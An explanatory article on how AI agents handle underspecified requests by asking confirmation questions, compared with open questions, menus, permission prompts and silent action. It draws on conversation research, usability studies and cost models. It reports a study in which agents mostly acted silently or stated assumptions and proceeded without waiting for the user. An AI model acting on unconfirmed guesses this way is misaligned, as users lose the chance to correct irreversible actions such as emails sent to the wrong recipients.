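# Confirmation questions in AI agents: asking "I'll do X, sound right?" instead of an open question

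## What a confirmation question is

In a confirmation question, an AI agent states what it takes a request to mean, or what it intends to do, and asks the user to accept or correct that before it acts, as in "I'll do X, sound right?" An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as moving files, sending email, running commands, and booking flights. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out, and a confirmation question is one way for an agent to deal with what is missing. Linguists who study conversation call the same move between people a request for confirmation, in which a speaker who partly knows something asks a listener who knows more to confirm it.

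An agent usually asks a confirmation question when a request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open a choice that affects the result. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) more formally defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine a single sequence of actions. The same request can therefore be complete for an agent that did the job last Friday but incomplete for one that has no record of it.

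*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what people leave out of their questions. It draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long reports. The paper examines 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. The most common addition was scope, such as a period or a place (45% of the 176), followed by technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

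### One request, five responses

Suppose a sales manager tells her agent, "Clean up the sales folder and send the report to the team." The folder holds 60 files, including 14 old drafts, and the third-quarter report exists as both a PDF and a spreadsheet. The address book has a sales group of eight people and a mailing list called "sales-all" with 45, including outside contractors. The agent cannot tell from her request whether to delete or archive, which version of the report to send, or who the team is.

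| Response | What the agent writes | What the manager has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent action | Nothing beforehand. Afterwards: "Done. The folder is clean and the report is out." | Find out later what happened |
| Stated assumption | "I'm assuming that 'clean up' means archiving the 14 old drafts and that 'the team' is the sales group. Starting now." | Read it in time, and object if it is wrong |
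| Open question | "What should I do with the files in the sales folder, and who should get the report?" | Compose an answer |
| Menu question | "Who should get the report? (1) The sales group, 8 people. (2) The sales-all list, 45 people. (3) Someone else." | Compare the options and pick one |
| Confirmation question | "I'll archive the 14 old drafts and email the PDF of the Q3 report to the eight people in the sales group. Sound right?" | Check the proposal, then accept or correct it |

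When Wen and colleagues gave three research agents questions with details removed, the agents most often acted silently. When they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and went on without waiting for an answer. In three of the four conditions, answers based on stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from runs that never noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may notice mainly serious gaps, which would make this comparison a poor test of stating assumptions. There was also no user reading along who could object to an assumption.

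Designers of voice assistants have for years had them state their assumptions to users. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a vendor's guide, gives the example "Next, I need the size of your peppermint latte", which states the assumed drink while asking for its size. Google's *Confirmations*, a design guide for voice-assistant apps, calls this kind of prompt an implicit confirmation, and calls a question that needs a yes before anything happens an explicit confirmation. A confirmation question is an explicit confirmation.

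An open question is a clarifying question that suggests no answer, so the user must compose one. A menu question lists two or more candidate answers. Anthropic gives its Claude agent a tool for menu questions, which asks one to four questions with two to four options each. The application that displays them can add an "Other" box for free text. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a copy of this tool for Java programmers. In its demonstration, a user asks which EU country to visit next, and the agent offers numbered options for interests, season and budget. The user can reply "1,2" or type something else.

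In a tool that presents questions as menus, a confirmation question has to appear as a choice between "yes" and "no", so it looks like any other menu on the screen. But it commits the agent to one option, which the agent will act on if the user agrees, whereas an ordinary menu offers several.

An assistant that only writes text can also handle an ambiguous request by covering several readings in one reply and letting the user sort through them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' control, includes this among the alternatives to asking. An agent with an email account cannot do this, because it has to send the report either to eight people or to 45.

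### The parts of the question, and the possible replies

The full confirmation question for the sales folder would be: "I take 'clean up' to mean getting the old drafts out of the way, and 'the team' to mean the sales group. I'll move the 14 drafts to an archive folder and email the Q3 PDF to those eight people. Sound right?" The first sentence gives the agent's interpretation of the request, the second gives the action it intends to take, and "Sound right?" invites a correction.

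The agent's reading and its proposed action can be wrong independently. The agent may be right that the drafts are in the way but wrong to archive them, because the manager wants them deleted. The Google guide similarly distinguishes confirming parameters (the style and colour of a pair of running shoes) from confirming actions (adding a session to a schedule). The short form "I'll do X, sound right?" leaves out the reading, so the user has to infer any misunderstanding from the action. This is easy with "I'll email the PDF to these eight people" but nearly impossible with "I'll apply the usual retention rule to the folder", which doesn't specify which files would be removed.

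People can check a guess with much less than a full sentence. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares humans and language models in a task where one person instructs another in what to build. The human builders checked their guesses with questions as short as "just blue?" and "repeat here?". The language models did not ask in this way.

The manager can say yes by typing one word or clicking a button, without checking the plan. But she has good grounds for saying yes only if she has checked three things against what she wanted: what will happen to the drafts, which version of the report will be used, and who is on the list of recipients.

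Amending the proposal takes a few more words, as in "Yes, but delete the drafts." Google's guide tells designers to expect what it calls one-step corrections, such as "No, 7 AM", where the user rejects a detail and replaces it in the same reply. This works only if the agent keeps everything the user did not change. Google warns against cancelling the whole exchange and making the user start over.

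A bare "no" is the least informative reply. The proposal contained at least three choices, and the agent knows only that she dislikes something about it. It has to ask again, probably with an open question, so she may have to answer two questions when an open question at the start would have needed only one answer. She may also mean that the agent should leave the folder alone, in which case it doesn't need to ask anything more.

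The software around the agent determines which of these replies reach it. In Anthropic's documentation, a user can respond to a tool request by approving it, approving it with changes, approving it and letting matching requests skip the prompt in future, rejecting it, suggesting an alternative, or giving the agent a different task. But the sample program in the same documentation treats any input other than the letter "y" as a refusal, even "yes, but leave the contracts alone". Anthropic presents this as a minimal example and suggests that developers build something richer.

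### Asking about intent and asking for permission

A permission prompt is a request to authorise one specific action, such as running a command, whether or not the user's intent is in doubt. For the sales folder it might read: "Allow the agent to move 14 files to Sales/Archive? Allow / Deny." The prompt would appear even if the manager had named every file in her request, because its purpose is to obtain authorisation. Conversely, an agent with full rights to the folder and the mail account needs no permission but still does not know who "the team" is.

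Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that the designers of agent security systems confuse whether an action follows the rules with whether it does what the user wanted. A program can compute a definite answer to the first question, for example by checking that the action is under budget and touches only permitted files. Bhatia and Neuman think a system can only estimate the answer to the second, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe the user's state of mind. They therefore object to calling the result "verified".

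Plan approval is a request to accept or reject a multi-step plan before the agent starts. A plan for the sales folder would list the steps in order (find the drafts, archive them, export the report, email it to the sales group) and ask for one decision on all of them. Like a confirmation question, it shows the user how the agent has interpreted the request, but a single yes covers many interpretations and can also give the agent authority to act. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user who approves a plan also chooses how much supervision follows. "Yes, and use auto mode" approves the plan and has a second model review later actions. "Yes, manually approve edits" approves the plan but still requires the user to approve each edit. "No, keep planning" lets the user tell Claude what to change.

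A single question can ask the user both to confirm that the agent has understood them and to permit the action, and some designers want it to do both. In *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, one approval request interrupts a risky action, lets the user check that the action matches their intent, and writes the answer into an audit record. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, separates requests for permission to use a tool from questions that call for "clarification rather than authorization", although both reach the user through the same channel. Combining the two interrupts the user once instead of twice, but agreement with the agent's understanding is easily taken for permission to act, and vice versa.

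In the sales-folder case this can happen in either direction. The agent asks "By 'the team' you mean the sales group?", the manager says yes, and the agent sends the report at once, although she had meant to read it first. Or she approves a prompt for permission to send email, and the agent treats that as approval of the 45 recipients, although the prompt didn't mention them.

The strictest separation between asking for information and asking for permission is in *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that tracks what a user has and has not authorised. One of its principles is "Missing context is not permission." When a customer wants to cancel a flight, the system first asks for the reason, offers five choices, and notes that the answer only supplies context. A separate message then shows the exact action and its consequences, such as a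 refund or a charge, and the customer must reply with the word CONFIRM. That reply authorises the action once, and a yes that is not tied to the displayed action authorises nothing. The customer must also approve the consequences. For example, a customer who pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate must agree to lose the remaining $152 as well as to make the booking.

The distinction between these forms matters because users seem to treat them differently. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gap is not a clean measure of attention. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes, and some of the rejections were presumably requests for changes, which users make by choosing "No, keep planning". Neither figure is about confirmation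 questions, but the gap suggests that the approval rate for one form could be very different from the rate for another.

### What asking costs

Every question costs the user something, and the costs are of different kinds.

A question first interrupts the user, who is doing something else when it arrives. Anthropic describes permission prompts as giving developers dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. The user then has to read the question, which takes little effort if it is open but can take a lot if it is a menu. Anthropic's limits allow four questions with four options each, so a single call can put 16 options on the screen. In Tzolov's version, each option also comes with a description of its implications.

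Most of the effort in answering an open question is thinking. Google's *Questions*, a companion to the guide on confirmations, warns that a wide question can put users on the spot and recommends it for subjects they already know well. Typing the answer takes further effort, more on a phone than at a desk.

The user waits for the agent to get to its question, and then the agent waits for an answer. In Anthropic's system, a request for input can stay pending indefinitely, and the agent's work is paused until somebody answers. If the manager hands over the sales folder and goes to lunch, and the agent asks a question a minute later, she comes back to an untouched folder.

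The last drawback, and the least certain, is that asking may make the agent seem incompetent. Nuance advises that needless confirmation can double the length of an interaction and frustrate users, and Google concedes that narrow questions can feel robotic and tedious. Both are vendors' design advice, mostly for voice systems, and neither is an experiment on how competent an agent seems to the people it questions.

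In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that 12 try to reduce how much the user must specify directly. But leaving the question out also causes problems, and they tend to appear late. Wen and colleagues describe a user who learns only from a finished report that a detail was missing, and then has to work out what went wrong, rewrite the request and run it again. The sales manager is worse off, since she cannot recall an email that 45 people have received.

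A confirmation question mostly saves the user thinking and typing. The interruption and the waiting remain, and there is somewhat more to read than in an open question. The user has less to do because the agent has already written the answer, but this also makes it easier to approve a proposal without checking it. Bhatia and Neuman warn that a system which stops too often for confirmation trains its users to rubber-stamp, saying yes without the checking that would have exposed a wrong proposal. A user can answer "Sound right?" without reading the proposal, while "Who should get the report?" is hard to answer without thinking of some people. If the agent proposes the list of 45, a manager who checked the recipients and wanted all of them will send the same reply as one who read only "Sound right?"

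## Why answering yes or correcting costs less than answering an open question

A confirmation question is easy to answer because the agent does work that an open question leaves to the user. People divide work the same way in conversation, which is where the most detailed measurements of that division come from.

### Sharing the work of being understood

In 1986 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs argued that people in conversation try to minimize their combined effort, not just their own, in reaching the point where both are satisfied that they understand each other. Clark and Susan Brennan restated this principle of least collaborative effort in 1991. It predicts, for example, that a listener who has half understood something will often guess at the rest. Saying "Huh?" would be easier for the listener, but the speaker would then have to repeat everything.

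Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, using video recordings of families and friends talking in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families. They looked for "other-initiated repair", in which a listener signals a problem with what a speaker just said and the speaker fixes it. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases, about one every 1.4 minutes. On average, three types of question accounted for 92% of the cases in a language.

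| Type | Example from the study | Sales-folder version | Reply it invites | Average length of the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Sorry, what do you want me to do?" | Say it again | 3.7 characters |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | "Who should get the report?" | Repeat or clarify that part | 10.4 characters |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | "You mean the eight people in the sales group?" | Confirm, as in "Yeah" | 13.0 characters |

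A confirmation question is a restricted offer because it proposes one candidate for the other person to accept or reject. *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction*, which uses the same three types, gives the example "you mean John?". "Who should get the report?" is an open question in the ordinary sense, but in this typology it is a restricted request because it picks out one part of what the manager said.

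The comparison with agents is also imperfect. Someone who asks "she had a boy?" is checking what the speaker just said, whereas the manager's agent has read her whole request and needs information she left out. Dingemanse and colleagues do include cases where the speaker fills in something vague or missing, which are closer to the agent's problem, but they recorded informal conversation, not people delegating work.

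The researchers measured each person's effort by the length of what that person said. When a listener asks a more specific question about something they didn't catch, the listener does a larger share of the talking, and the speaker's reply is shorter relative to the original utterance. This held in all 12 languages. The researchers see some altruism in it, because a selfish listener could say "huh?" every time, but people tend to choose the most specific question they can.

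People often have a practical reason for saying "huh?" Dingemanse and colleagues estimate a 39% probability that a repair question is an open request under ordinary conditions. The probability rises to 78% when there was noise during the original utterance, and to 76% when two people were talking at once or the listener was busy with something else. A typed request reaches an agent intact, so an agent has less reason to reply "Could you clarify?" than a person in a noisy room.

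On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the utterance that caused the trouble, and this ratio did not differ between the three types. A restricted offer moves work from the person answering to the person asking, but by this measure it doesn't shorten the exchange.

When one person asks another a confirmation question, the asker does more work so that the other person can do less. When an AI agent asks, the extra work matters much less, because nobody minds how hard a program works to write a sentence. But the measure counts only the effort of producing words, and the user still has to read what the agent writes.

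The sales-folder example is similar. The open question from the earlier table is 17 words long, and a full answer ("Archive the old drafts and email the PDF to the sales group") takes 12. The confirmation question is 24 words long, but the manager can answer it in one. The whole exchange is only four words shorter, but she writes 11 fewer. If she reads 240 words a minute and types 40, both fairly ordinary speeds, the open version takes her about 22 seconds and the confirmation about eight. These figures leave out thinking and checking, which could easily take longer than the reading and typing.

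A closer human parallel to instructing an agent is the building game in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, where only the player giving instructions can see the target structure. Annotators counted 999 confirmation questions and 960 clarification questions in 547 dialogues, so players commonly offer guesses. Builders often act first and then ask "like that?", which makes sense because mistakes with blocks are easy to undo. They also interrupt with guesses about what comes next, such as "Are we repeating the pattern with orange and yellow?" If the guess is right, a yes can replace several instructions.

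### What the user saves

Answering an open question requires recalling the answer or working it out, while checking a proposal requires recognizing whether it is what you wanted. Recognition is usually easier than recall, since people who can't remember a colleague's surname often know it when they hear it. The sales manager may need a moment to remember that the big mailing list is called "sales-all", but she probably knows straight away whether outside contractors should see the report.

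It is less clear how much time recognition saves. In *Contextual Response Interpretation for Automated Structured Interviews* (Sahijwani, Dhole et al., 2023), 139 people answered the same market-research questions about their lifestyle and their skin and hair care twice, first by typing to a chatbot and then by clicking options on a web form. As a rough measure of thinking time, the researchers recorded how long people took to make their first key press or click after a question appeared. For the 12 questions that allowed only one choice, this averaged 10.7 seconds when people typed and 11.4 seconds when they clicked. People started sooner with clicking on six of those questions and with typing on the other six.

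If recognition saved a lot of thinking, people should have started clicking sooner than they started typing, but the study's design makes that comparison hard to interpret. Everyone typed first, so they had already thought about each question by the time they saw the options. The web form also showed them their typed answer and asked them to pick the options that matched it, which added reading and a matching task. The menu questions also had about four options on average, whereas a confirmation question has one proposal to check.

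Sahijwani and colleagues report that input time was "much longer" in the chat than on the form. The typed answers averaged 4.65 words, which would take about seven seconds to type at 40 words a minute.

A one-word reply can also convey more than the user would have bothered to write. When the chatbot asked what kind of hair day people were having, they tended to type answers like "good" or "not bad". Their typed answers averaged 3.4 words, while the options they later clicked averaged 7.7. A manager in a hurry might answer "Who should get the report?" with "the team", which doesn't tell the agent exactly whom to include. If the agent instead proposes eight people by name, her yes answers the question, provided she read the names.

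An agent also has to interpret free text. In a sample of 27 conversations, four people read each typed answer and tried to match it to one of the options. Their agreement with each other was only moderate, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the respondents' own choices was similar (0.44). The best model in the study matched 64% of answers to the right option, but it was a version of BERT, a small language model by current standards, so its accuracy is weak evidence about today's agents. The human disagreement is more relevant because it suggests that many of the answers were unclear, and an agent that gets an unclear answer may have to ask another question.

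A confirmation question about one detail also shows the user what the agent is unsure of. Dingemanse and colleagues point out that a question such as "Who?" shows that the listener has understood everything except one part, so the speaker needs to supply only that part. If the agent asks "Could you clarify?", the manager can't tell which part was unclear and may rewrite the whole request. If it asks "By 'the team', do you mean the sales group?", she can see that the problem is with "the team". An open question such as "Who should get the report?" works just as well, because the benefit comes from asking about one specific thing, not from proposing an answer. A proposal that bundles several choices may not have this benefit at all. The agent's full proposal for the sales folder, for example, doesn't show which details are guesses.

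The manager may also learn from the proposal that the agent can archive files, has found 14 drafts, and has matched "the team" to a group of eight. An open question like "What should I do with the files?" leaves all of this out, and she might never have thought of archiving.

*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) tested whether people can work out from a robot's questions what it has learned. The robot asked a series of questions about the user's preferences, and participants then rated how well it seemed to understand each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood). They correctly inferred what the robot had learned, whether it was more or less certain. But the researchers had chosen questions specifically to reveal what the robot had learned, because they doubted that people who failed with these would learn much from more ambiguous ones. The result shows that questions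 can inform users about an agent, but it probably overstates how much ordinary questions do.

An easier answer is of little use if it is wrong. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, studied how the questions a robot asks affect the accuracy of people's answers. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, studied the same problem for software agents that ask people to classify data. They identified five common features of such questions, which are the agent's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of context, the agent's predicted answer, and a request for feedback. In one study, people labelled data about their own activities. In another, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were at work, and the researchers compared these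 judgements with what the strangers had reported.

Rosenthal and Dey proposed that some set of these features gives the most accurate answers. A confirmation question always includes the prediction but may include none of the other features. If the agent asks only "You mean the sales group?", the manager doesn't learn how unsure it is or that it also found a list of 45 people. She may need to know both to answer correctly.

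### A yes comes faster than a no

In speech, people answer yes/no questions quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) compared the timing of answers in ten languages. The average gap between question and answer was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, with language averages ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A later comparison of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap between speakers of 59 milliseconds.

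These gaps are so short that people must start preparing their answers while the other person is still talking. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* puts the time needed to find a word and get ready to say it at more than 600 milliseconds, and to build a sentence from scratch at well over a second. Yes/no questions presumably make this preparation easier because there are only two main answers. But Stivers and colleagues timed only yes/no questions, so their results don't show how much slower answers to open questions are.

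For spoken answers, the difference in preparation time may be only a second or so, which is small compared with the ten or eleven seconds people spent thinking in the market-research study. A short reply should therefore help more when the user has to type.

Stivers and colleagues also found that people confirm faster than they disconfirm. Conversation analysts call a related pattern the preference for agreement, where "preference" refers to the form of replies, not to what people privately want to say. Agreement tends to come promptly and plainly, while disagreement tends to come late, often after a "well" or with an apology or a reason. Some of that delay may be politeness, and some may be extra work, because a person who says no usually has to explain why or offer something else.

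Saying yes to a confirmation question takes less effort than correcting the proposal, even when the proposal is wrong. The easiest reply is therefore the correct one only when the proposal is right.

Answers that included a nod, a head shake or a squint were faster than answers given by voice alone. A "Yes" button is perhaps the nearest equivalent on a screen. An ordinary "No" button is just as fast to click, but it leaves the agent without the correction it needs.

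Timing on this scale applies to live conversation, where ignoring a question is awkward. Written exchanges put less pressure on people to reply. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users often initiate repairs but that many are never completed. Similarly, if an agent's user has gone to lunch, making a question easier to answer doesn't help until they come back.

### Where the saving disappears

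If the agent guesses wrong, the user has to read the proposal, notice the mistake and supply the right answer. If the manager wanted something different on all three points, she would have to write something like "No, delete the drafts and send the spreadsheet to everyone on sales-all." That is 12 words, as many as her answer to the open question, and she also has to read a longer question. If only the drafts are wrong, "Yes, but delete the drafts" takes five words, so a mostly correct proposal still saves her typing. Whether confirmation questions save effort on average depends on how often the agent guesses right and how much effort each kind of reply takes.

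Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to get more specific when they need more than one attempt to fix a misunderstanding. The probability of an open request such as "huh?" was 17% if the previous request had also been open and 20% if it had been restricted. After a bare "no", an agent could also get more specific by asking "Is it the drafts or the recipients?" That question is easier to answer than "What would you like me to do?" and doesn't make the manager repeat the parts that were right.

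Short spoken replies are also easy to mishear. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused* describes an experiment at Brown University in which people asked a Baxter robot to fetch things. The robot either never asked questions, always asked them, or asked only when it judged a question necessary. Asking selectively was more accurate than always asking, contrary to the researchers' expectations. One reason was that the speech recognition software misheard some replies, for example hearing "yes" as "hand". A longer reply would usually give the software more context when it mishears a word.

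A 300-word plan takes 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, while "Which format do you want?" takes a second or two and the answer may be just "PDF". When the missing detail is a single word that the user knows, an open question takes about as little effort as any question can, and putting a guess in a long sentence adds to that effort.

Other things besides length slow people down. In the market-research study, people took 10.9 seconds to start clicking on a question with eleven options, but 20.6 seconds on one with three, which asked how they like their skin to feel after applying moisturiser. The annotators chose "None of the above" for half of the typed answers to the moisturiser question, so people may have been slow because none of the options quite fit. These results don't establish that a poor fit slows people down, though, because the annotators chose "None of the above" even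 more often (58% of the time) for a question about handling unexpected stress, and people started clicking on that one after only 8.6 seconds.

Recognising what you want also requires already having a preference. If the agent proposes a formal report in five sections to someone who has never thought about the format, a yes means only that nothing about the proposal bothered them at the time. The researchers Wen and colleagues observed often added missing details only after seeing an answer, which suggests that people don't always know what they want from a report until they see one.

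The participants in the market-research study often clicked options they had not implied in their typed answers. The list may have reminded them of something true they had left out, or they may have settled for the closest option. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and an agent that receives a yes has the same uncertainty.

Open questions can do better here, but they take more effort to answer. Typed answers to the question about stress averaged 7.3 words, compared with 2.7 for the options people clicked, and Sahijwani and colleagues judged the typed answers more informative. Across all 12 questions, the annotators chose "None of the above" for 26% of typed answers, so the options left out a good deal of what people wrote.

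## When to confirm, ask openly or just proceed

A confirmation question is worth asking if it burdens the user less than the mistakes it can be expected to prevent. It prevents a mistake only if the user notices that the proposal is wrong. The detection rate, the share of wrong proposals that the user notices and corrects when asked, therefore often determines whether an agent should confirm a guess or ask an open question.

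### A cost model

The model in this section is an illustration. Nobody measured the numbers in it, which are all in seconds of the user's time.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is right, here 0.8. The user needs time *a* (5 seconds) to read a confirmation question and say yes, and a further *r* (30 seconds) to correct a wrong proposal. An open question that settles the matter takes *o* (40 seconds). Cleaning up after the agent acts on a wrong guess takes *L* (600 seconds). The chance that the user notices a wrong proposal is *d*.

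| Option | Expected cost | If the user catches every wrong guess (d = 1) | If she catches half (d = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed silently | (1 − p)L | 120 | 120 |
| Confirm | a + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L] | 11 | 68 |
| Ask openly | o | 40 | 40 |

A user who gets a confirmation question always spends time a on it. If the guess is wrong (probability 1 − p), she either catches the error and spends r correcting it, or misses it and loses L. If she catches every wrong guess (d = 1), the expected total is 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 seconds, far less than the alternatives. If she catches only half (d = 0.5), it is 5 + 0.2 × (15 + 300) = 68 seconds, and the open question is better. The two break even at a detection rate of about 0.75.

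A confirmation question beats silence much more easily than it beats an open question. At p = 0.8, confirming is better than silence as long as the user catches more than about 4% of wrong guesses. If the user catches all of them, confirming is better whenever p is below about 0.99. So in this example, a user's carelessness can justify asking an open question but hardly ever justifies asking nothing.

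The best choice also changes with p. For a user who catches half of the wrong guesses, the open question takes the least time on average when p is below 0.89, the confirmation question when p is between 0.89 and 0.98, and proceeding without asking when p is above that. For a user who catches every wrong guess, confirming is faster than the open question at any p, even when the guess is certain to be wrong, because reading and correcting it takes 35 seconds and answering the open question takes 40. But if a correction took 50 seconds, because most of the proposal was wrong, confirming would be faster only when p was above 0.3.

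When mistakes take longer to fix, a confirmation question compares better with proceeding without asking but worse with an open question. If a mistake takes 6,000 seconds to fix instead of 600, the user has to catch about 98% of wrong guesses before confirming beats asking openly. If it takes only a minute to fix, proceeding without asking takes an average of 12 seconds of her time, about the same as a confirmation question that she always checks.

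The model underestimates the time open questions take because it assumes that the agent always learns what the user wants from the answer. People's typed answers are often unclear, and if the agent misread only 5% of them, an open question would take 40 + 0.05 × 600 = 70 seconds on average, slightly more than confirming with a detection rate of one half.

The model also leaves out the interruption itself. A one-minute interruption adds the same amount to both kinds of question, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But it lowers the value of p above which proceeding without asking is better than a carefully checked confirmation, from 0.99 to 0.89. L may also be larger after a mistaken yes than when the agent doesn't ask, since a user who thinks she has already checked the recipients has less reason to look at them again.

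### Expected utility and the decision to ask

The argument for treating a question as one of several options, each with an expected value, predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that helped users of Microsoft Outlook schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to use her calendar, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then did nothing, opened the calendar with its guess filled in, or asked whether she wanted an appointment. This was a confirmation question, because she could reply "yes", "sure" or "do it".

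Horvitz gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

and the expected utilities of doing nothing and of asking have the same form. Each is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best option is whichever line is highest. Asking is usually worse than acting when the user does want the service, because it delays her, but better than acting when she doesn't. Its line therefore tends to be highest in the middle, which gives two thresholds.

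Suppose acting has a utility of 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if she doesn't. Doing nothing has a utility of 0.4 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't, and asking has a utility of 0.8 if she wants it and 0.7 if she doesn't. With these made-up utilities, LookOut should do nothing when p, the probability that she wants the service, is below 0.43, ask when p is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act when p is above 0.78.

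The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require more confidence before opening one. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold for acting should fall. LookOut let users set the utilities themselves or simply choose the two thresholds. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing or asking. Horvitz recommends this kind of "doing less" when a program is uncertain. An agent that archives the manager's drafts instead of deleting them does something similar, because a wrong guess can then be reversed.

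Horvitz's framework doesn't include the option of asking an open question. It also assigns a single value to asking when the user doesn't want the service, whether the user correctly says no or says yes without thinking. That difference matters most in the cost model above.

### Confidence thresholds in spoken dialogue systems

Designers of telephone and voice systems had to decide when to confirm because speech recognition software often misheard people. The software gave each result a confidence score, which the system compared with thresholds. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) gives four possible responses to a user who says "I can see a red building".

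| Confidence | System's response | Closest equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | "Ok, can you see a tree in front of you?" | Silent action |
| Fairly high | "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?" | Stated assumption (implicit confirmation) |
| Fairly low | "A red building?" | Confirmation question (explicit confirmation) |
| Low | "What did you say?" | Open question |

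Commercial systems worked in much the same way. Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation* describes a high and a low threshold that determine whether the system accepts what it heard, asks for confirmation or rejects it. Nuance advises designers to use implicit confirmation only when confidence is high, since users may miss an error or be unsure how to correct it.

Designers usually set the thresholds by intuition. Skantze instead estimated how much speech each choice would require, using 2,007 utterances that 16 Swedish speakers addressed to a navigation system. The system guided pedestrians through a virtual city and located them from their descriptions of what they could see. Skantze counted the syllables spoken by the user and the system together, because the total predicted users' satisfaction better than the other measures of efficiency.

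The resulting formulas closely resemble the cost model above, with cost measured in syllables. Accepting a wrong interpretation adds the syllables needed to recover from the misunderstanding, and rejecting a correct one adds those needed to get equally useful information again. Both kinds of confirmation add a few syllables every time, plus the expected cost of failure.

The best response depended on what the user had said as well as on how confident the system was. "I can see a mailbox" rules out 78% of the places where the user might be, so it is very useful if heard correctly and very misleading if not. Skantze's figures imply that the system should ask "A mailbox?" whenever the probability that it heard correctly is between about 0.11 and 0.76. "I can see a two storey building" rules out only 12% of places, and asking about it is never worthwhile. Mishearing a destination wastes far more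 speech, about 262 syllables, so the system should ask about a destination unless it is more than about 96% sure.

Users left 82% of wrong implicit confirmations uncorrected. If a stated assumption takes three seconds to read and users catch only 18% of the wrong ones, the cost model gives a total of about 102 seconds, only a little better than the 120 for silence. The 82% figure comes from one small study of an early system, and Skantze suggests that users often didn't realise what the short spoken fragments were for. An agent's written "I'm assuming that 'the team' is the sales group" is much clearer, but it helps only if the user is reading at the time.

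Skantze's model leaves out the possibility that a user says yes to a wrong explicit confirmation. It counts only the syllables in the question and the reply, so it effectively assumes that users catch every wrong confirmation. It does include the opposite failure, in which the user doesn't confirm something that was correct, which happened 33% of the time.

A system also has to decide how much to believe a yes. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, used conversation data to learn how a system should update its confidence after the user responds to a confirmation. Their method did significantly better than the fixed rules that most systems used. If users always accept a correct proposal and reject half of the wrong ones (a detection rate of 50%), a yes should raise the agent's confidence from p = 0.8 to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about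 89%. With a detection rate of 90%, it should rise to about 98%.

### How newer methods decide whether to ask

An agent built on a language model rarely mishears a request, but it has to estimate whether the request is complete, which is harder to score than a sound recording. Two methods published in 2026 approach this differently. Both deal with clarifying questions in general, and neither compares confirmation questions with open ones.

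*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates two reasons an agent can be unsure. A search for "a shirt" might be difficult because the shop sells hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a size. Asking the user helps only with the missing size, and a single confidence score doesn't show which problem the agent has. Matsnev therefore has the agent write down two numbers at each step, one for its confidence that its next action will make progress and one for its uncertainty about the request. The second number runs from 0 (fully specified) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent must ask for clarification if it reaches 0.5.

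Matsnev tested this with five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were warranted with the share of underspecified requests it asked about. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence score and 36% higher than for agents that also kept a record of their past scores. On the shopping tasks, it was 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21 respectively for those agents.

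These are large improvements over weak baselines. Since half of the requests were underspecified, an agent that always asked would get an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as the new method's score on household tasks and well above its score on shopping tasks. On accuracy, which penalises needless questions more heavily, the method beats always asking on household tasks (68% on average, compared with 50%) but not on shopping tasks (49%).

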